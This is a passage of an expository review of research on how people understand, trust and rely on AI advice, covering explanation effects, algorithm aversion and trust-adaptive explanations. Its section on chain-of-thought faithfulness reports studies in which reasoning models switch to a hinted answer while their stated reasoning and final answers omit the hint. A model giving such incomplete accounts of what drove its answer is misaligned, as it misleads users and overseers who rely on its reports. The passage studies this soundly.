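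Writing an explanation made the moderated group less confident, as it had with zips. It had little effect on the online group, who spent about 7 minutes writing, compared with 11 for the moderated group. The online group's ratings fell clearly only when they saw their mistakes, and ended up lower than before they had seen any explanation. People who use an AI at work and rarely learn whether they have interpreted it correctly might not notice the illusion.

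The low scores don't prove that every rating was too high. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which facts mattered more than others. A person could know that and still fail to predict whether the AI would put an applicant's risk at 50% or 70%.

### Understanding people and understanding algorithms

In 2013, an American court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years of detention, partly because an algorithm rated him as likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and nobody could examine how it had calculated his risk. Judges don't usually explain how they assess such risks either, but people object to this less. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suggest this is partly because people wrongly think they understand how other people decide.

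Three experiments with about 400 people each tested this. Participants read about either a person or an algorithm that assessed defendants, screened job applicants from video interviews, or diagnosed joint disease from scans. Half rated their understanding straight away. The other half first explained the decision process in detail and wrote "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. Each average below is on a scale from 1 to 7 and comes from a separate group of about 100 people.

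| | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for screening applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who did not have to explain first felt they understood the human better than the AI, by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Among those who had to explain first, the gap was 0.2 points for judges, 0.3 for radiologists and 0.8 for recruiters.

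Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people project their own way of deciding onto other people. Someone who wonders how a judge assesses a defendant imagines assessing the defendant herself and assumes the judge reasons as she does. She does this less with an algorithm because it seems less like her.

Two further experiments, each with 400 people, support this account. In one, Bonezzi and colleagues told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. After trying to explain the judge's process, those who heard it was easy lowered their ratings of how well they understood the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for those who heard it was difficult. This information did not reliably change how far ratings fell for the algorithm. In the other experiment, some participants first described how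 they differed from a radiologist. When they then tried to explain the radiologist's process, their ratings of how well they understood the radiologist fell by 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for those who had not considered the differences. Describing how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

Projection is one way of using theory of mind, and it works when the other person thinks as you do. In the story of Sally and the marble, a three-year-old who answers "in the box" attributes his own knowledge to Sally, and an adult who projects her own reasoning onto a judge can make a similar mistake. Theory of mind can therefore make people feel they understand a decision without helping them predict it. If the account is right, people should also feel they understand an AI better when it seems more like them, as a chatbot that writes in the first person might. Bonezzi and colleagues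 made the human seem less similar, but they didn't test the effect of making the algorithm seem more similar.

The experiments also never tested whether people knew how judges or algorithms decide. The evidence for an illusion was the lower ratings, but a person may understand judges fairly well and still lose confidence because the knowledge is hard to put into words. The experiments show that people can't easily justify their feeling of understanding other people, which is weaker than showing that they understand judges no better than algorithms.

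Bonezzi and colleagues report another experiment in which the illusion led people to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. They note that it could also lead people to trust algorithmic decisions more. Someone who is inclined to favour applicants of her own sex may assume that a recruiter does too, and so prefer the algorithm.

### Empty explanations

If people can feel they understand something without knowing how it works, an explanation might increase their trust without giving them any information. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which researchers asked people about to use a library copier if they could go first. When the researchers had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researchers said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information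 to the request.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested explanations in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanation, and ten saw "placebic" explanations, such as a statement that the app needed her details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The other ten read that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and also saw how certain the system was about each meal.

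Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5. For the most direct statement about trust, "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median was 3 with no explanation, 4 with the empty one and 5 with the real one. For most of the other trust statements, the medians for the two explanations were equal. The empty explanation also raised participants' sense that they understood how the algorithm processed the data as much as the real one did, from a median of 3 to 4.

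The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other two groups did. If the texts had made no difference, there would have been only about a 2% chance that all eight were among the 20 people who saw one. However, the "empty" explanation also told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to just having an explanation.

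Other experiments have found that poor explanations can make people trust an AI less. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw plausible but bogus explanations followed the AI less often than those who saw none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty reason may persuade people only when they have no strong view of their own and don't examine it closely, as in the queue for a copying machine. The nutrition study can't settle this because it had only ten people in each group, all with a background in computing.

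### Explanations that leave out the cause

An explanation can be clear and detailed but still wrong about the AI. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. Faithfulness matters especially for reasoning models, which are language models that write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can leave out something that influenced the answer, even though they look like a record of how the model reached it.

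Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models for this, using a method from earlier work by Chen and colleagues:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint is the only thing that has changed, so it very probably caused the switch.
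4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Faithfulness rate* = switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. The overall rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for those presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for those presented as the model's own previous answer.

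Users may see even less of this, because many products show only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. Young found words connected with the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Suppose the doctor tells a chatbot that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia, and it answers that the patient has pneumonia, citing a cloudy patch in the left lung. She may treat this as a second opinion, even though the colleague's suspicion partly influenced it. Understanding the stated reason better wouldn't help her discount that influence, because the answer doesn't mention it.

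These rates depend heavily on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. For his main figures, Young used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which put the overall rate at 69.7% and the rate for the professor's opinion at 53.9%. A second method, which first accepted any chain containing certain phrases, put them at 82.6% and 97.3%. Results also differ between studies. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8%, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. The finding that models often leave out something that influenced their answer is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

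*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. An incomplete account may still be accurate in what it includes, just as a doctor can honestly describe the signs of pneumonia without mentioning that a colleague made her look for them. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, but a user deciding whether to accept an answer still needs to know about an influence that can make it wrong.

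Readers can also misunderstand how a model uses its own reasoning text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the steps that two reasoning models had written for simple maths problems. They asked participants which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

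In one example, the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres. An earlier sentence gives that distance, but removing that sentence changes nothing, probably because the distance also appears in the question. The sentence that does affect what the model writes is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." This test of understanding is demanding and perhaps unfair, because when two sentences contain the same fact, removing either may have no effect even if the model uses the fact. The models also solved all the problems correctly, so a wrong choice on this test didn't mean accepting a wrong answer.

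### What people's own ratings can show

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave 128 people charts that explained AI predictions, with and without a written commentary by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. The commentary raised felt understanding, measured by agreement with "I understand how the model works", by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction by 0.26 points. In a statistical analysis, felt understanding accounted for 0.24 points of the increase in trust.

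Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure people's mental models objectively. Their statement about understanding is also ambiguous in the same way as the question about the wireless speaker, since people could agree with it because they now knew how to read the chart. The commentary also sometimes gave people other reasons to trust the AI. For an AI that finds faulty circuit boards, it included the result that inspectors' accuracy had risen from 88.6% to 96.3% when they used such charts. People who trusted the AI more after reading this may have been responding to its record.

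A study that measures understanding only by self-report can show that an explanation made people feel informed, but not that it informed them. Adding a test, such as asking people to predict the AI's next output, would help separate the two. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with empty ones to see how much of an effect comes from the content. However, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that testing whether people can predict a model's outputs or detect its errors doesn't directly show whether they understood the explanation.

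Felt understanding is still worth measuring because it helps predict whether people will use a system, as in the skin-cancer experiments. But it may also make them less inclined to check the system's answers.

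## What happens to correct AI advice that people do not trust?

People who distrust an AI reject more of both its correct and its incorrect advice, so their distrust prevents some errors and causes others.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured this by asking people to rate their trust after every decision. In one task, doctors diagnosed fictional patients from their age, gender and symptoms, choosing from four conditions. In another, people with a university degree answered school science questions that had two possible answers. Everyone worked through 30 problems in the same way:

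1. The participant gives a first answer.
2. The AI's answer appears with a confidence, such as 85%, and the participant gives a final answer.
3. The participant learns the correct answer.
4. The participant rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, based on all the problems so far.

The AI was simulated. For each problem, a program picked a random confidence level between 50% and 95%, then made the AI's answer correct with that probability. The AI was right 71% of the time, and the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own. Some people answering science questions had a different AI, which overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time.

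Srinivasan and Thomason looked only at problems where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its incorrect diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

Srinivasan and Thomason found that trust and switching to the AI's answer had correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 across the tasks. These figures aren't comparable with the r = .25 in the experiment on student dropouts, because they grouped decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which hides most of the variation between people and between cases.

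### The cost of each error

The four percentages apply only when the doctor and the AI disagree. As an example, suppose the AI is correct for 71 of 100 patients and the doctor alone would be correct for 74. The simulated AI made its errors at random, so they were unrelated to the doctors' errors.

- In about 18.5 cases, the AI is right and the doctor is wrong (71% × 26%). Accepting the advice adds a correct diagnosis.
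- In about 21.5 cases, the AI is wrong and the doctor is right (29% × 74%). Accepting the advice loses one.
- In the other 60, both are right or both are wrong, so switching to the AI's answer can't change the total.

The table shows how many correct diagnoses doctors would lose in each way. The second column repeats the calculation for an AI that is right in 90 cases, assuming doctors would accept and reject its advice at the same rates.

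| Correct diagnoses lost per 100 patients | AI right in 71 | AI right in 90 |
|---|---|---|
| By rejecting correct advice, when trust is low | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| By rejecting correct advice, otherwise | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| By accepting incorrect advice, when trust is high | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| By accepting incorrect advice, when trust is lower | 1.7 | 0.6 |

With the AI in the study, low trust leads to about five extra wrong diagnoses because people reject correct advice, and high trust leads to about four because they accept the AI's errors. With the better AI, the figures are about 6.5 and 1.3. The harm from distrust therefore grows as an AI improves, unless people notice the improvement and trust it more.

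Combining the percentages gives 78 correct diagnoses for doctors with low trust and 79 or 80 for those with high trust. These totals are approximate because the "otherwise" and "lower" groups both include decisions made with moderate trust. Both totals are higher than the doctors' 74 or the AI's 71. Trust seems to have changed how readily doctors accepted advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad, which is measured by d′ and is about 0.9 in both cases.

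The counts also give every diagnosis equal weight, although missing pneumonia may be much worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an AI to doctors may worry more about overreliance, because it could be liable for the result. Such a company might tolerate a lot of underreliance, even if patients would do better with less of it.

Some rejections of correct advice were also sensible given what the person knew at the time. Suppose a doctor is right 74% of the time and can't tell which of her diagnoses are shaky. She should switch to the AI's answer only when its confidence is above 74%, because below that her own diagnosis is more likely to be right. Even if she followed this rule perfectly, she would reject about 46% of the correct advice that contradicted her and accept about 26% of the incorrect advice.

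By that standard, rejecting 40% of correct advice or accepting 26% of incorrect advice is not obviously wrong. The 68% rejection rate is well above what the rule would produce, so it is better evidence that doctors relied on the AI badly. A doctor who knew which of her diagnoses were likely to be wrong could do better than the rule.

### Whether distrust causes the rejections

The study's design largely rules out the possibility that doctors with low trust rejected correct advice because they faced harder cases. Participants rated their trust before they saw the next problem, and the program decided whether the AI would be right without considering how hard the problem was. The problems also came in random order, so low trust could precede hard cases more often than easy ones only by chance. Chance could still matter somewhat, because each task used only ten sequences of problems, and several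 people could get the same unlucky sequence.

The design doesn't separate the effect of trust from the effect of the AI's recent errors. A doctor who has just seen the AI miss a diagnosis may lower her trust rating and also ignore its next answer. Her lower trust may lead her to ignore it, or the error may directly cause both the lower rating and the ignored answer. Her reaction could also be reasonable. The errors were random, so a recent one didn't make the next answer less likely to be right, but she wouldn't know that and would still be learning how accurate the AI was.

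Another problem is that Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, so a person who generally distrusted the AI contributed many of the low-trust decisions. If confident doctors gave the AI low ratings and also kept their own answers, their self-confidence could explain both. The first study had only 20 doctors, which implies roughly 260 disagreements in total, so each of the four percentages is based on a limited number of decisions.

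### Algorithm aversion

Experiments that randomly decide who sees a program's errors provide stronger evidence about cause. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 people in total. They found that seeing an algorithm make mistakes increases "algorithm aversion", their term for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm.

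In the first study, 361 people used information from former business students' applications to predict how successful the students had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model did the same task. One group practised on 15 students and saw how accurate their predictions were. A second group saw only the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, with $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

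Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a model's results were less likely to choose it, even though its predictions would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own. They found this reluctance in all four studies that varied what people saw, including one in which the alternative was another participant's predictions.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even people who had seen the model do better were clearly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The fourth study's result pointed the same way but was inconclusive.

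In the first study, people rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average confidence in the model fell after they saw its errors, while their average confidence in their own predictions hardly changed after they saw their own errors.

| What people had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
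| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Some of this loss of confidence was justified, because people had expected far too much. In the largest study, 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Those with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. People who had seen its results expected about 15, which was much closer, yet they made worse choices.

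People should have compared the model's rankings with their own, which in this study were off by about eight places on average, nearly twice as much as the model's. Most people seemed to need more confidence in the model than in the human before they would choose it, since the majority of those who were equally confident in both chose the human. Seeing the model make errors did not always have a large effect. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

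These results seem to conflict with the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, in which feedback made people rely on an AI more. The difference may come from how often each AI appeared to be wrong, though neither team tested this. The speed-dating AI answered a yes/no question and was usually right, so people mostly saw it succeed. The model for business students missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so most of its predictions would have looked like mistakes, even when they were better than the participant's.

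### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his real weight. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the estimate was an average of other people's earlier guesses.

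Participants could then change their guesses. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The same preference appeared when people predicted songs' positions in the charts (37% and 21%) and how attracted one stranger would be to another (38% and 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

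The main difference between the two sets of findings is probably whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the appreciation experiments had not seen any. Some participants in the aversion studies hadn't either, and Logg and colleagues point out that those people either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Seeing errors may therefore turn an initial preference for algorithms into aversion.

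Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the aversion studies, without showing anyone how the model had performed. To determine their bonus, 88% of people chose the model over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore come from people trusting their own judgment too much.

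Professionals may be especially prone to discounting good advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in national security with 301 members of the public on four estimates, including the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or people, so they may not have disliked algorithms in particular. But they lost the benefit of the advice, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

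People can also prefer an algorithm to a person and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 other people. One more guess adds almost nothing to an average of that many, so participants should have adopted the estimate. They moved their own guesses only about a third of the way towards it.

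The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* faced several conditions that discourage people from taking advice. They were professionals, had already given their own answers, and saw each of the AI's mistakes. But the study didn't include a human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether the doctors would have forgiven a colleague for the same mistakes.

### Adjusting the advice to the user's trust

If people rely on an AI badly when their trust is very low or very high, the system could change what it shows them at those times. Srinivasan and Thomason tested several ways to do this. When a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the AI's answer came with a short supporting explanation. When trust was above 8, it came with a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote both kinds of explanation. Other participants saw an explanation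 either every time or never.

When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced rejection of correct advice by 13–31%, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced acceptance of incorrect advice by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. These accuracy figures cover only disagreements at low or high trust, so the gain across all problems was smaller.

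Srinivasan and Thomason added the two error rates together to check whether each remedy had reduced one error only by increasing the other. The sum fell by 9–38% with supporting explanations and by 19–36% with counter-explanations, so people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, as well as more willing to accept or reject it.

Explanations worked less well when they were shown all the time. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, perhaps because many of these explanations supported wrong answers and the doctors stopped trusting them. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones.

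Srinivasan and Thomason also tried delays on the science questions. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking made little difference. The message was untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This approach gives people some control instead of another argument for the algorithm's answer.

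In a final experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. The model answered each science question ten times. Its most common answer was used as the advice, and the share of runs that gave that answer was used as its confidence. Thirty people saw only the advice and the confidence, and another 30 also saw an explanation when their trust was low or high.

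| When the person and the model disagreed | No explanations | Explanations based on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Incorrect advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

People with low trust rejected correct advice from a real language model about as often as the doctors rejected correct advice from the simulated AI. This suggests that distrust can still keep people from using correct advice from language models, although the experiment used a small model and didn't test whether people judge its errors more harshly than a person's. Some of the improvement may also have come from extra information about the model's uncertainty, because people saw a counter-explanation only if the model had given the other answer in another run.

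Explanations were assigned at random, but the comparisons between conditions at low and high trust depend on ratings that people gave during the session. If an explanation raised someone's trust, their later decisions would no longer count as low-trust, so the groups being compared might contain different kinds of people. Each condition also had only 20 doctors.

These remedies would be harder to use outside an experiment. Participants rated their trust after every problem and learned the right answer immediately, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of a session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

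A supporting explanation can also be persuasive when the advice is wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason instructed GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each possible diagnosis, even if it didn't "believe" that diagnosis was correct. So a doctor with low trust could receive a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis and would have to find the flaw herself.

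## Do explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice?

An explanation might help a person spot an AI's mistakes. If a program labels an X-ray as pneumonia, a doctor has reason to doubt the label if the program highlights the patient's pacemaker, and reason to believe it if the program highlights a cloudy patch of lung. Explanations like these would help her accept more correct labels and fewer incorrect ones. But an explanation might instead make every label more convincing, for instance because it looks like the product of careful work, and she would then accept more incorrect labels as well as more correct ones.

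Both hypotheses predict that people will accept more correct advice, so telling them apart requires looking at how people respond to incorrect advice. In most experiments, explanations either didn't change how often people accepted incorrect advice or made them accept it more often. The clearest exceptions are experiments where the explanation made the answer easy to check.

Early experiments often used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. Following such an AI more often improves people's results, so better results couldn't show whether explanations had helped people notice errors or just persuaded them to agree. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) instead used tasks on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, such as the law school admission questions. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right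 and wrong, and did not make them more accurate than seeing the answers alone did. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that even explanations written by humans had this effect.

### The cost of checking

Some researchers attribute these results to biases that people can hardly avoid. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people weigh the effort each way of deciding takes against its benefits, often without being aware of it. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, but the answer is sometimes wrong. A person can also solve the problem herself or use the explanation to check the AI's answer. In many earlier experiments, checking took about as much effort as solving, so the explanation gave people little reason to check. To answer a reading comprehension question, for example, a person has to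 read a passage, and reading the AI's written explanation takes similar effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, because finding a way out of a large maze is much harder than checking a route that is already drawn. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI predicted which was the real one. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

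In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants worked on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25). The other half worked on large mazes (50 by 50). People who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. In large mazes, people who also saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers than those who didn't, and got more mazes right. The route made no clear difference in small mazes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted. It also didn't help in medium mazes, where they had expected it to.

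An invented example shows how weighing effort against reward could lead to these results. Suppose people earn 100 points for a right answer and lose points for effort. They lose 5 points for solving a small maze and 4 for checking a highlighted route through it. For a large maze, they lose 50 points for solving it but only 5 for checking the route. The AI is right 80% of the time, and anyone who finds that its route is wrong must then solve the maze. Checking the route through a large maze therefore earns 100 − 5 − (20% × 50) = 85 points on average.

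| Average points earned | Small maze | Large maze | Large maze, right answer worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer unchecked | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Solve the maze alone | 95 | 50 | 0 |
| Check the highlighted route | 95 | 85 | 35 |

In the small maze, people earn as much by solving it as by checking the answer, so the highlighted route brings no benefit. In the large maze, people do best by checking the answer if they have the route and by accepting it unchecked if they don't. When a right answer is worth only 50 points, checking the answer in the large maze is no longer worthwhile.

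Further experiments supported other parts of this account. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard the explanations were to use. For instance, they replaced the highlighted route with a written list of moves such as "left, up, right, up", or changed the route's colour after it crossed a wall. Explanations that took less effort to use did more to reduce acceptance of wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for being right, and they put a higher price on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

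### Explanations that people can check

A highlighted route through a maze is an unusual explanation because it also proves the answer. Anyone who can follow it to the exit without crossing a wall knows that the answer is right, however the AI found it. Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer, and that most don't. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows the doctor which area influenced the program, but she still has to judge whether that area shows pneumonia.

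The verification argument and the cost-benefit account are compatible, since people need to be able to check an answer and to find checking worth the effort. The mazes easily met both conditions because every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules. A language model, however, can support a wrong answer with a fluent argument that has no obvious flaw.

Even when an explanation contains a visible flaw, people may not use that flaw to judge the advice. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score. Three scores were accurate, judged against ratings by graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

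Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts about the applicant had affected the score. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers lowered the bars as well, so that the charts contradicted the CVs. In one chart, an applicant's final grade and English skills counted against them, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues expected participants who compared the chart with the CV to notice the mistake.

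Even without a chart, people noticed something wrong with the inaccurately low scores. They found these scores more surprising than the accurate ones, and their own ratings differed from the low scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate scores. The charts did not make the low scores more surprising, and people who saw them gave ratings closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't. The charts had little effect on how people used the accurate scores.

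The cost-benefit account could explain why the charts didn't help, since comparing five bars with a CV may take as much effort as judging the CV directly, but it doesn't explain why they did harm. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that simply having an explanation made the scores more convincing. The charts changed what people did and raised their felt understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, but people who saw them did not report more trust in the algorithm.

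The harmful effect came from an exploratory analysis, after the predicted effect failed to appear, so it needs confirmation. Also, every inaccurate score was far too low. Smaller errors, or errors in both directions, might have had a different effect.

### Explanations that only argue for an answer

Many explanations give reasons for an answer without giving people a new way to test it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw photographs and specifications of 16 cars, along with a verdict on each car from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The verdicts were right for 75% of the cars in the study. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a short written explanation of each verdict. A third saw the separate verdicts the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications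 alone, and a fourth saw these separate verdicts with explanations.

The table splits the same 240 people twice, first by whether they saw explanations and then by whether they saw the separate verdicts. The last column gives d′, calculated from the percentages with the signal detection formula.

| | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 |
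| With explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by the 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points mentioned earlier, mostly because people accepted more correct advice. With explanations, d′ was slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment does not rule out that explanations slightly improve people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Only a quarter of the advice was incorrect. People overrode 40% of that incorrect advice without explanations, and the results are compatible with a rate anywhere between roughly 31% and 44% with them.

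Accepting more advice helped people in this experiment because the AI was better at the task than they were. They made the right decision 61.8% of the time without explanations or separate verdicts, and 66.9% of the time with both. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have been right 75% of the time. When people overrode the AI, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one about two-thirds of the time.

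The separate verdicts affected people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. For cars where they did, showing the verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and acceptance of incorrect advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. People may have treated the two verdicts as independent opinions, although both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

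Showing the separate verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted. People in this experiment had no way to learn what a conflict meant, because conflicts didn't predict errors and people never found out whether their decisions were right. In other systems, a conflict might be a useful warning sign.

Detailed information about an AI's reasoning can also distract people from the case itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors. The explanations in the used-car experiment may have had a similar effect, though that experiment didn't test this.

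### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually support their answers with facts, even when nobody asks for an explanation. Unlike the bar charts for job applicants, these facts are meant to show why the answer is true and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examines which features of such answers affect whether people accept them.

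In the first part of one study, researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions about general facts, health or law, and mathematics. Participants agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was correct and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. In the second part, participants tried again after seeing examples of follow-up requests, such as asking for sources or a different explanation, but this rarely changed their answers.

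Across both parts, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT's answer was wrong. In seven of these cases, they had checked a source. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT's answer was based on the wrong board size, which one participant noticed only after checking the sources. Contradictions also made people suspicious. For example, one answer included the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo and that each had hosted them twice.

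Kim and colleagues then tested these features on 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes/no questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Participants saw each combination of correctness, explanation and sources once, in random order, and did not learn during the task whether an answer was right.

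Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both correct and incorrect. Sources made people accept fewer incorrect answers. They also made people accept more correct ones, but the increase was smaller than with explanations. People accepted fewer incorrect answers when an explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

These results fit the verification argument. A source gives readers evidence from outside the model, and a contradiction shows them that something is wrong even if they don't know the answer. A consistent explanation of a wrong answer provides neither outside evidence nor a sign of error. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contained contradictions, so the finding about contradictions depends on a few questions.

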